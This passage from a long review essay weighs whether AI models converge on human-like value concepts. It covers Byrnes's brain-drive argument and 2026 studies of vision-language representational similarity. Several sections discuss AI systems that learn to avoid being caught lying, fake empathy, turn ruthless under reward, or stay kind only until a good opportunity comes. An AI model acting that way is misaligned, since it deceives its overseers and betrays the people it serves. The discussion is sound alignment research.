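Each possibility is the basis of an argument against relying on convergence, but not everyone who makes these arguments proposes emulating brains instead. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the most detailed account. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he wants to work out how human social drives operate and write something related into the code of future AI systems. Someone who accepts his premises would therefore still need a separate argument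 for brain emulation.

### The brain's own training signals

Byrnes thinks human values begin with the signals that train the brain, which are part of its architecture. He divides the brain into two subsystems. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, issues rewards and punishments by rules set in the genome, such as that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a similar proposal from 2016, that evolution built many specialized cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex.

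*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) compares the steering subsystem to the rule that scores a chess program's games. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned all of its strategy, but the scoring rule determined the goal of that strategy.

Humans have a much longer list of rewards, and Byrnes thinks it includes social ones. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes one he calls Approval Reward. When you are talking to someone and you are paying attention to each other, your brain rewards you if she seems pleased and punishes you if she seems displeased. Later, the same thing happens when you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects this occurs thousands of times a day, and he thinks it is the source of the pride people take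 in following norms when nobody is watching.

He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the owner notices it following a rule. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, but it could still break them in private. The human reward responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, not only to what others see.

The argument has two premises, that people's values depend on innate social rewards and that training a network to predict text does not give it any. If both are true, making the network larger will not give it human-like values.

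Chen and Macosko offer some evidence for the first premise. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use, contain thousands of cell types. Most of the variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the learning regions mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko infer that learning regions grow by copying a general-purpose design, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuitry. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. Stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus of human patients has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

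This is better evidence that a steering subsystem exists than that it is the source of human values. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated innate program is swallowing, and a count of cell types doesn't show how many are involved in shame rather than swallowing. The human evidence consists of case studies, and one of the effects of stimulation was déjà vu, which isn't a drive. Stimulating these regions can therefore probably evoke states that also depend on the rest of the brain. The article is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so it isn't independent support for his view.

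Byrnes's more specific proposal, that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce both compassion and spite, is still a hypothesis. His examples in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* are meant to show the kind of algorithm researchers should look for, not to be complete and accurate descriptions.

Even if human values depend on such rewards, a network without them might still have the concepts and lack only the motives. Byrnes's comparison with psychopaths suggests this. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people and only made them better at faking empathy. Faking empathy well requires some understanding of what others feel and expect.

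The argument for the stronger claim, that moral concepts themselves need drives, rests on how people judge new cases. Before surgeons performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, writers had said little about whether it is right to move a heart from one body to another. Someone who imagined the operation might have felt horror, or gratitude on the patient's behalf, and such reactions helped to settle whether it was more like a desecration or a gift. A network trained on earlier text could only have extended people's verdicts on grave robbery, surgery and charity. On this view, having a moral concept involves consulting one's reactions as new cases arise, so a network could reproduce every past verdict without being able to judge new cases in the same way.

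### What human text records

People with social drives wrote nearly everything a language model learns from. Their sympathy, shame and indignation influenced which stories they told and how the characters behaved. A network that predicts this writing well must model the effects of those drives, even if it has none itself.

Byrnes accepts much of this reply. He points out that people predict sounds when they listen to someone else, but have to send commands to their throat muscles to speak. In a language model, predicting and speaking are the same operation, because the model outputs the word it predicts. It therefore does what it has learned that people do, and Byrnes writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs come with the behavior. He even thinks current language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward.

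He attributes about 99% of what language models can do to imitation of this kind. To illustrate the point, he makes up some odds that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem: $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after all further training. One can compare the two stages in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds of success:

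$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.30}{10^{-3}} \approx 8.$$

Prediction supplies about 95% of the total in this example. Although the figures are not evidence, they show how further training can turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one while supplying little of what it knows.

If a model's good behavior comes from human text, that behavior may weaken as other kinds of training contribute more. Developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks with checkable answers, which reinforces whatever behavior works. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that an AI system can get impressive abilities either by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks only search can take the system far beyond what people already know, and that search will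 make the system ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

A commenter on the post doubts that imitation and search are so distinct. The commenter argues that people also invent things by pursuing goals, and most keep their social instincts as they do, so a network that imitated people well enough would imitate their way of inventing, including their restraint. Byrnes answers that language models imitate what people know at a given time but not how they learn. For example, a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would pick up the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the general ability to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

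Even if Byrnes is right about learning, that would not settle what happens to values, because a system could start learning in a new way while keeping, at least at first, the dispositions it acquired from people. Whether those dispositions would last is an empirical question. His argument is a reason to expect them to erode, but it does not prove that they would.

### Whether natural concepts depend on the observer

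The natural abstraction hypothesis assumes that the world itself makes some summaries better than others. For example, a gear's angle would be a better summary than the positions of its atoms. But the best summary can depend on what the observer is able to detect, even for a system as simple as a gas in a box.

Suppose a wall divides the box, with $N$ atoms of one gas on the left and $N$ atoms of a different gas on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. Entropy, $S = k \log W$, depends on the number $W$ of microscopic arrangements that fit what the observer can measure ($k$ is a constant). When someone removes the wall, each of the $2N$ atoms has twice as much room, so $W$ grows by a factor of $2^{2N}$ and

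$$\Delta S = k\log 2^{2N} = 2Nk\log 2.$$

A second observer, whose instruments cannot distinguish the two gases, finds the same gas everywhere before and after, and calculates no change. Each observer correctly predicts the result of every experiment they can perform. Physicists call this grouping of arrangements coarse-graining, and the atoms alone do not determine which grouping to use.

Still, a summary can be objective once it is clear what the observer can detect and do, because anyone with the same instruments would get the same answer. But the convergence case is about what very different systems will learn, and their instruments may differ.

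The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as one kind of organism perceives it. A tick senses temperature gradients and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap only a little. Koepke and colleagues apply this idea to AI models. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who held that what an organism can do in its surroundings shapes what it perceives, and Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it talked.

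Koepke and colleagues found that the image and language models they compared agree on broad categories but arrange the contents differently. For a picture of a car, an image model's closest match may be another car photographed in the same pose, while a language model's closest match for the caption may be a caption about the same make of car. They conclude that the models have overlapping Umwelten, or perceptual worlds, rather than one shared picture of reality.

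Value concepts look more vulnerable to this problem than the concept of a gear does, because many of them describe how a creature relates to its surroundings. A fall from a roof can kill a person but not an ant. Most people find long isolation punishing, while adult tigers normally live alone. A system that could restore itself from a backup would have little use for our concept of death, unless it had to predict the behavior of creatures that die.

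### The human viewpoint in the data

The best reply to the argument from the Umwelt is that language models have to predict people, because people wrote their training text. Even photographs mostly record the wavelengths that human eyes see, in scenes that somebody thought worth keeping. A model trained on these data can take on much of the human viewpoint without having human senses.

Accepting this reply means conceding that human data explain much of the convergence that Huh and colleagues attribute to reality. Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of representation. They think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Agreement between image models and language models is also weaker evidence if both learn from records that one species made for its own purposes, because the two kinds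 of model are then not independent sources.

The concession does little to help the case for brain emulation in the short run, because a network can learn human-like concepts without a human architecture, whether those concepts come from reality or from human data. But the source affects how far we can rely on this in future. If reality were responsible, any capable system would learn the same concepts, however its developers trained it. Human data can have this effect only on systems that learn from them, so a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from simulations might end up with less human-like concepts. An emulation would start with human perception and needs, although it would require a convincing simulated body to keep them.

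### Understanding a value without caring about it

A trained model, like a confidence trickster, could have our value concepts without the motive to act on them. Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it, and that nobody minds. Knowing this won't make the observer want to join the queue unless the observer already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to fit in, or sympathy if Ahmed looked sad, but those feelings come from their social drives rather than from the facts.

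Knowing what others feel doesn't make an agent care about them. Hunters and soldiers use their understanding of other minds to kill more effectively. Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will come to cooperate in the other 5%. Most people would, but he thinks this is because they value cooperation for its own sake.

Emulation would close this gap only if it copied the circuits that make a person care about things. If Chen and Macosko are right, those circuits may be the hardest part of the brain to copy. The cortex repeats a few designs, while steering regions such as the hypothalamus contain hundreds of distinct small circuits, and most of their cell types are extremely rare and poorly understood. An emulation with an accurate cortex but only a rough guess at the hypothalamus might talk and remember like the original person but want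 different things.

Even faithfully copied motives might lead to different behavior in a new situation. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about this for AI systems with drives modeled on ours. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he tends to imagine getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more powerful mind might think of lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would hold it back. But people also take pride in being honest before an imagined audience, and that pride might survive a change in power. Byrnes went back and forth on the question for a long time. The same worry applies to a brain emulation that thinks much faster than any person or can make thousands of copies of itself.

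### Whether an existing concept is easier to aim at

Defenders of training can grant that understanding is not the same as caring and still share Wentworth's hope that developers could connect a concept the model already has to its choices, instead of building a new one. A rough calculation shows why this might be much easier. Suppose the model has a million internal concepts that could guide its behavior, and each example the developers provide rules out half of the remaining candidates. Twenty examples would be enough to identify one concept, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Teaching the concept from scratch would take far more examples. Byrnes gives this some support by describing the further training of language models as favoring some of their existing patterns over others, not creating new ones.

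The calculation assumes that the examples distinguish between the candidates. Suppose developers punish a model for lying but catch only 90 of every 100 lies. The rule "lying is bad" wrongly predicts punishment in the other 10 cases, while "getting caught lying is bad" is right every time. More examples of the same kind strengthen the case for the wrong rule. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects systems trained by reward to shift from the first rule to the second. A model that understands people well will already have both concepts, so training can pick out the wrong one as easily as the right one.

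Selecting for good behavior runs into a similar problem, since kindness that will last and kindness that will end at the first good opportunity can look identical in training. In a made-up example, 40% of a model's behavior after learning to predict text is lasting kindness, 10% is opportunistic kindness and 50% is neither. Removing the last group through training raises the other shares to 80% and 20%, but their ratio is still four to one. Byrnes thinks the ratio in text-trained models is favorable because kindness in human writing does not usually turn into betrayal. He expects the ratio to get worse as developers reward success by any means.

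On this account, imitation gives a language model both concepts and habits of acting on them, and these habits are at least something like motives. Representational convergence does not explain the habits, because a network that only labels photographs could share all of our categories without having any habit of kindness. The best evidence that trained models might care about human values is therefore what they learn to do, rather than how closely their representations resemble ours.

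Byrnes also doubts that anyone knows how to give a future system a goal based on a complicated idea expressed in words, such as what people would want if they knew more. He thinks suitable goals have to be simple, concrete, easy to check immediately or related to people's feelings. However, he has in mind brain-like agents that learn from reward. The difficulty may be smaller for language models, which already respond to training on concepts that they picked up from text.

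Researchers disagree about how stable imitated kindness is. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents the dispute as a fictional dialogue in which the pessimist compares a language model to an alien actress, who could play a kind person without being one. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude currently behaves in a fairly human way, but argues that this might not last, because the training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. A model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how such a character behaves, and its inductive biases might lead to behavior that human reflection would not. A brain emulation would also have to extrapolate, but it would do so through human reflection.

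### What each argument predicts

If moral concepts depend on consulting innate reactions, models should match human judgments well on familiar cases and less well on cases unlike anything people have written about. Researchers could test this by training models of increasing size on text from before 1967, asking them about heart transplants and comparing their answers with what people came to think. The convergence view predicts that the gap will shrink as models grow, whereas the argument from drives predicts that it will not. Byrnes's version also predicts that models will become more ruthless as more of their ability comes from being rewarded for success, even if they still represent human values as accurately.

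If natural concepts depend on the observer, similarity between systems should depend on how much their data reflect the same senses and interests, and not only on the systems' size or skill. This is hard to test because Huh and colleagues also expect little similarity between systems whose inputs share little information. A fair test would give two systems equally detailed records of the same events through very different sensors, such as cameras and sonar. The convergence view predicts that as the systems grow, they will come to organize those events in the same way. The argument from the Umwelt predicts that they will agree on broad categories but continue to differ within them.

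If understanding and caring are separate, researchers should be able to train two models that represent human values equally well but choose differently in new situations. They should also be able to change what a model pursues while leaving its value concepts mostly intact. If the convergence view is right, models with more human-like value concepts should instead make more human-like choices, including in situations their training did not cover.

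## Do artificial networks converge as they grow?

The 2024 experiments suggested that vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. In 2026, four research groups re-examined that evidence, mostly with the same 1,024 captioned pictures and many of the same models. They all found more similarity than chance would produce. They disagree about whether the similarity grows for any reason other than model size, and about how detailed it is.

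### How size alone can raise a score

A similarity score can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues trace this to the number of units in each layer (width) and the number of layers (depth).

Layer width affects centered kernel alignment (CKA) because each input in a wide layer resembles itself much more than it resembles any other input. The kernels of two unrelated networks therefore both have large entries on the diagonal, which compares each input with itself, and small entries elsewhere. This shared pattern raises their CKA score.

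An idealized case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two independent representations have $d$ units each, and their activities on $n$ inputs are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. After centering, each of the $d^2$ entries of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of unrelated products, and its square averages $n-1$. In $X^\top X$ the off-diagonal entries behave the same way, but the $d$ entries on the diagonal compare a unit with itself and come to about $n-1$ each, or $(n-1)^2$ when squared. Therefore

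$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)^2 + d^2(n-1)} = \frac{d}{d+n-1}.$$

With a width of 768 and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated systems have a chance CKA score of 768/1,791, or about 0.43. With a width of 4,096, the score is 0.80. Chance neighbor overlap at $k = 10$ is about 0.01 at both widths. Using more inputs would also fix the problem for CKA, since the chance score falls below 0.01 with 100,000 inputs and a width of 768.

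The bias persists when two networks really are similar. For a simple model of a shared signal, Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA approaches 1 as width increases and the set of inputs stays fixed, however weak the signal is. They also checked real vision models that differed mainly in width. The score that shuffled, meaningless pairings could reach rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

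Greater depth tends to raise the reported score by chance, because that score is usually the best match among all pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 10. This effect grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, $M$. The excess over a typical chance score grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$, so going from 4 pairs to 16,384 raises this limit by a factor of about 2.6. But larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so the biases from depth and width together make similarity appear to increase with size, as the convergence hypothesis predicts.

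The remedy is null calibration. Keep the pictures in order, shuffle the captions so that each picture gets the wrong one, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles, take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceed and make it the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

To correct for depth as well, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the best match it produces. They then compare the real best match with these chance best matches, which come from the same number of attempts.

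### What calibration leaves

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. For each measure, they computed the correlation between a pair's similarity score and its language model's rank at predicting text.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
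| Distance left after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the overall arrangement of those inputs. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and compatible with it.

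Although the table shows a loss of trend, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, although the calibrated CKA scores did not rise steadily with the models' ranks. The same contrast appeared when the researchers replaced pictures with video clips, provided the video model was large enough. With small video models, similarity stayed low whichever language model they used.

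Gröger and colleagues tested whether models agree on how close neighbors are, and not only on which inputs are neighbors, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. At its narrowest setting, raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0, which they take to mean that the models don't share local distances. This is weak evidence, because at that setting hardly any two inputs count as close. Each model's kernel then contains little except its diagonal, so shuffling the captions barely changes the score whether or not the models agree. At a wider setting, some similarity above chance reappeared, though it leveled off for the largest models.

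### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues, in October 2026, argued that the calibration could itself have removed the trend in CKA. Their argument starts from an exact formula for the average CKA under shuffling:

$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1}, \qquad p = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} \bar K)^2}{\lVert \bar K \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $\bar K$ is a layer's centered kernel, $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $p$ is the layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies. If all activity varied along one line, $p$ would be 1. In the idealized case above, $p$ is about 439, and 439/1,023 gives 0.43 again. Real layers spread their activity unevenly, so their effective dimension can be far below their width, and it differs from layer to layer.

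That difference causes trouble when the reported score is the best over all layers. The calibration threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, but the best match may come from another pair. Some invented numbers show what can happen:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Best CKA over all layer pairs | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Chance level of the pair with the best CKA | 0.20 | 0.20 |
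| Highest chance level of any pair | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score calibrated by the highest chance level | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Score calibrated by the pair's own chance level | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The larger model is more similar at the layer that matters, but the calibrated score falls because another layer has become easier to match by chance. Neighbor overlap does not have this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

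Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models as a rank correlation with model size. Calibrating the best match lowered this correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families, and the raw score grew faster than that level only in Pythia. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not change the trend's sign in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

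Their explanation doesn't fit all their results. If the problem is that the threshold comes from the wrong layer, calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the best should have restored the trend in LLaMA, as they predicted, but the trend came out at −0.88. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for any such trend to be statistically significant. The two groups' results also differ for CKA with a correction for width. Calibration eliminated its trend in the pooled comparison by Gröger and colleagues, but changed it by 0.06 or less within each of the four families. Part of this disagreement may come from differences between families, because the first correlation is across all models together and the second is across sizes within a family.

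More worryingly, Shi and colleagues found that these trends can reverse when one preparation step is left out. Before comparing models, Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activity values and then scaled every vector to length 1. With both steps, the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models showed rising similarity to vision models, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. Without the clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A few units with very large values can dominate the distances in a language model, which is a reason to clip them. But a conclusion about how networks represent the world should not depend so heavily on this step, which here affects even the measure that held up after calibration.

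### More inputs, closer neighbors

Calibration corrects for chance, but not for a test set too coarse to reveal fine differences between models. In a set of 1,024 assorted pictures, the nearest neighbor of a steam locomotive may be a tram because the set contains no other locomotive. Two models can both place the tram nearest even if they represent finer distinctions differently.

Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 image-caption pairs as queries but used each model to find their nearest neighbors in a larger collection, first of a million pairs and then of 15 million. They removed near-duplicates, which would have created easy matches. The neighbors did get closer. For the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.80 to 0.91 when the collection grew to a million.

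Agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell as the number of picture-caption pairs grew. Overlap at $k = 10$ dropped from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbor for every 12 pairs tested. Overlap at $k = 1$ fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, which for ten neighbors among 15 million is less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance is too low a standard for convergence, because identical representations would agree on neighborhoods of every size.

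Pairs of models that work in the same medium, either two language models or two vision models, did much better, keeping overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. So the fall is not an automatic result of having more candidates. Language models and vision models each have a stable fine structure, but it differs between the two kinds.

The score held steady when the number of neighbors stayed at one hundredth of the collection's size as the collection grew. Among 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbors, a broad category with too many members to be close neighbors. The original test used about the same fraction, with 10 neighbors among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is coarse agreement.

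The link between similarity and skill depends on the same ratio. With a million pairs, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 at $k = 10$, but they were more similar when $k$ was one hundredth of the collection. On the small set, Gröger and colleagues had found that the rise in similarity with skill was clearest at $k = 10$ and flatter at $k = 100$, about a tenth of the inputs. Together, these results suggest that as language models improve, they become more similar to vision models mainly at one level of detail, finer than the broadest groupings and much coarser than individual resemblances.

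Shi and colleagues object to calling the fall a collapse of similarity. With $k$ fixed, each neighborhood's boundary moves inward as the collection grows, so the test depends on finer and finer distinctions between inputs. They prove that the number of neighbors on which two models disagree depends on how many inputs cross that boundary when one model's distances replace the other's. Small differences between the models matter more when the boundary encloses only inputs that are very alike.

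They measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. As the sets grew, overlap at $k = 10$ between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, about elevenfold, while the chance level fell about 64-fold. Overlap fell much less between different vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Scores for 10 and 100 neighbors were nearly equal whenever the neighbors made up the same share of the set. They had planned to test the underlying law on new data but did not, because none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check.

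A score at $k = 10$ measures finer similarity on a million inputs than on a thousand, so the drop in score between them is not evidence that the models became less similar. But at this finer scale, vision and language models still share few close neighbors, while models of the same kind share many.

### Better captions and newer models

Short captions might explain the low similarity, since Huh and colleagues had found higher similarity with longer ones. Koepke and colleagues tested this with the ImageNet collection, in which every picture belongs to one of 1,000 classes. They had a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each picture, then compared vision-language similarity with the similarity between two good vision models, which served as a ceiling.

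Longer descriptions increased the similarity between vision and language models at first, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. With the longest descriptions, CKA between vision and language reached 83–92% of the ceiling. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the order of all distances, reached only 51–58%. The scores differ because a few dominant directions of activity largely determine CKA. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each kernel, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the weaker ones. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker directions, so those directions were not noise.

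Other results fit less neatly with the idea that models share categories but arrange their contents differently. When Koepke and colleagues compared distances only among pictures of the same class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling. When they compared only the centers of the classes, vision and language scored 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to these baselines, agreement within classes is about as good as agreement between them. The shortfall is largest in the full ordering, which also ranks distances within classes against distances between classes. Still, ImageNet classes are already narrow, and reducing each class to its center removed much of the loss that the weaker directions caused, so a good part of the disagreement lies within classes.

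Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models had closed the gap, repeating the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models did not follow the line fitted to the older ones when skill was measured by tests of scientific questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The line predicted their similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would have. The result was similar when models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning were left out, and when larger versions of DINOv2 were used.

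The old trend line still accounted for 49% of the variation among newer models when skill was measured by predicting text, and 30% when it was measured by choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. This weakens the claim of saturation, because text prediction is the skill that Huh and colleagues used. There is also little reason to expect that getting better at arithmetic would change how a model arranges pictures of dogs and bridges. The result does count against the broader hypothesis that any gain in competence brings models closer together. The vision models stayed the same while the language models improved, so nobody yet knows what would happen if both improved.

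Another objection is that the original test paired each picture with a single caption, although real pictures have many valid captions and a caption fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each caption. Neighbor overlap fell as they added versions on one side only, even when they counted any version of the right item as a match. They attribute the drop to a flaw in the measure, which confuses a difference in the number of versions on each side with a difference in how the models represent them. A modified score, which lets the number of neighbors vary with the local density, stayed stable. The result is therefore little evidence for or against convergence itself, but it shows that the original test used unusually favorable data.

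### Relations without distances

Neighbor overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences by adding a measure that is global but ignores distances.

Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The tree for $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two systems have in common. In the example of five situations introduced with the similarity measures, each system had a single unit, so its tree links the situations in order of activity: the bad meal, the forgotten promise, the hidden fault, the speeding driver and the punch. Both systems put them in this order, so all four links match and the overlap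 is 1, although their neighbor overlap was only 0.8.

After calibration, all of the same 204 model pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues conclude that convergence in relations extends beyond local neighborhoods to the global structure. However, the tree score and neighbor overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, so it is unclear how much the tree score adds.

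Shi and colleagues answer that it adds little, because a minimum spanning tree has to contain the link from every input to its nearest neighbor. If a tree left one of these links out, adding it would create a loop that includes a longer link from the same input. Removing the longer link would then give a shorter tree than the original, so the original was not minimal. In system A of the example, three of the four links join a situation to its nearest neighbor. The exception is the link between the hidden fault and the speeding driver.

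In Shi and colleagues' comparison of 136 pairs, about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared were between nearest neighbors. The remaining links, which carry global information because they join separate clusters, also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this matching increases with model size. The tree therefore gives some evidence of shared structure beyond the closest neighbors, but not yet much evidence that this structure is converging.

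The other half of the study by You and colleagues gives a better test of distances than the narrow version of CKA did. They kept the shared neighbors and shared links fixed, but gave each one a weight that falls as the two systems' distances for it differ:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_A - \log D_B \rvert}{\tau}\right).$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two distances, each relative to the typical large distance in its own system, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost 0 at $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, neighbor overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value. Tree overlap fell at almost the same rate.

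Any two systems that aren't identical would score lower as the tolerance shrank, so the drop alone proves little. More importantly, the rise in score with model size also flattened. Better models shared more neighbors, but they were not learning to put them at the same distances. The same pattern appeared with video and text, and with another distance measure that follows the local shape of the data.

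### Whether more training would settle the differences

One network's distances might be a stretched version of another's, which would lower CKA but leave every neighbor in place. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen to two idealized learners that train on the same data with different contrastive objectives. With unlimited data, one ends with squared distances $D$ and the other with

$$D' = 2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

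where $t$ is a setting of the objective. At $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The larger one stays larger, but it is no longer twice as large. This would explain the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found while leaving a common order underneath.

Real vision and language models don't fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues found that allowing any stretching of the distances that preserved their order removed only about 0.1% of the mismatch or less beyond what a simple rescaling and shift removed. The models differ in which pairs are closer, not just in the units of their distances.

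Even two runs of the same learner need not agree. If a network computes its output by applying a linear map $W$ to its representation $h$, then for any invertible $V$

$$Wh = (WV^{-1})(Vh).$$

The representations $h$ and $Vh$ can have different distances and neighbors yet produce identical outputs, so no amount of data can favor one of them. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbors, relative distances or CKA within the set tolerance with any finite training set. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples, so convergence depended on a routine choice by the engineer as well as on the amount of data.

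Nonlinear networks trained on small images behaved partly as the theory predicted. With the penalty and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both neighbors and relative distances. But runs without the penalty also agreed on neighbors, contrary to the prediction. In another experiment, all 64 pairs of networks trained on 500,000 images with the two contrastive objectives failed to agree even on neighbors. These networks are tiny compared with current language models, so the results can't show what happens at large scale. They are still evidence against assuming that training on the same world is enough for convergence, whatever the objective.

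### Why coarse agreement matters for values

The four groups accept that vision and language models sort things into similar broad groups, but that exact distances match much less well. They also have evidence that this broad match is closer for more skilled language models, at least among older models and with the usual preparation of the data. Whether the overall arrangement converges remains open. Models of the same kind are much more similar to each other. In the ImageNet tests, six language models from different families ordered descriptions within a class almost identically, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. However, all six read the same descriptions and had learned from similar text.

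Two systems can agree about broad categories while disagreeing completely about details. Suppose both clearly separate 1,100 situations into the same 100 kinds, with 11 situations of each kind. Each situation's ten nearest neighbors are then the other ten of its kind, so neighbor overlap at $k = 10$ is 1, even if each system arranges the situations within each kind at random. With random arrangements, the overlap at $k = 1$ would be only 0.1.

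Suppose one of the kinds is deception, which includes a friend who pretends to like a present, a seller who hides a fault and a doctor who conceals a fatal diagnosis. One system puts the doctor closest to the friend, because both mean to be kind, while the other puts the doctor closest to the seller, because both withhold something the other person needs to know. Both systems have a concept of deception, and a test with ten neighbors would show no difference. But if each learned that the friend's lie is acceptable and extended this verdict to the nearest case, only the first would excuse the doctor.

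None of the four studies used moral cases, but their results indicate how to test for shared value concepts. Comparing two systems on a thousand assorted situations would mostly show whether they recognize the same kinds of wrong. To find out whether they would treat a new case alike, researchers would need many situations of each kind, similar enough that people have to think about which ones belong together.

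## Do larger models become more like the human brain?

Most of the evidence on whether networks become more like the human brain as they grow comes from brain scores, which measure how well a model's activity predicts recorded brain responses. For language, these scores rise with model size and then level off, and part of the rise may be unrelated to what the models learned. For vision, scores rose for years as models became more accurate, but scores on recordings from monkeys have since begun to fall.

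### Early gains from size in language

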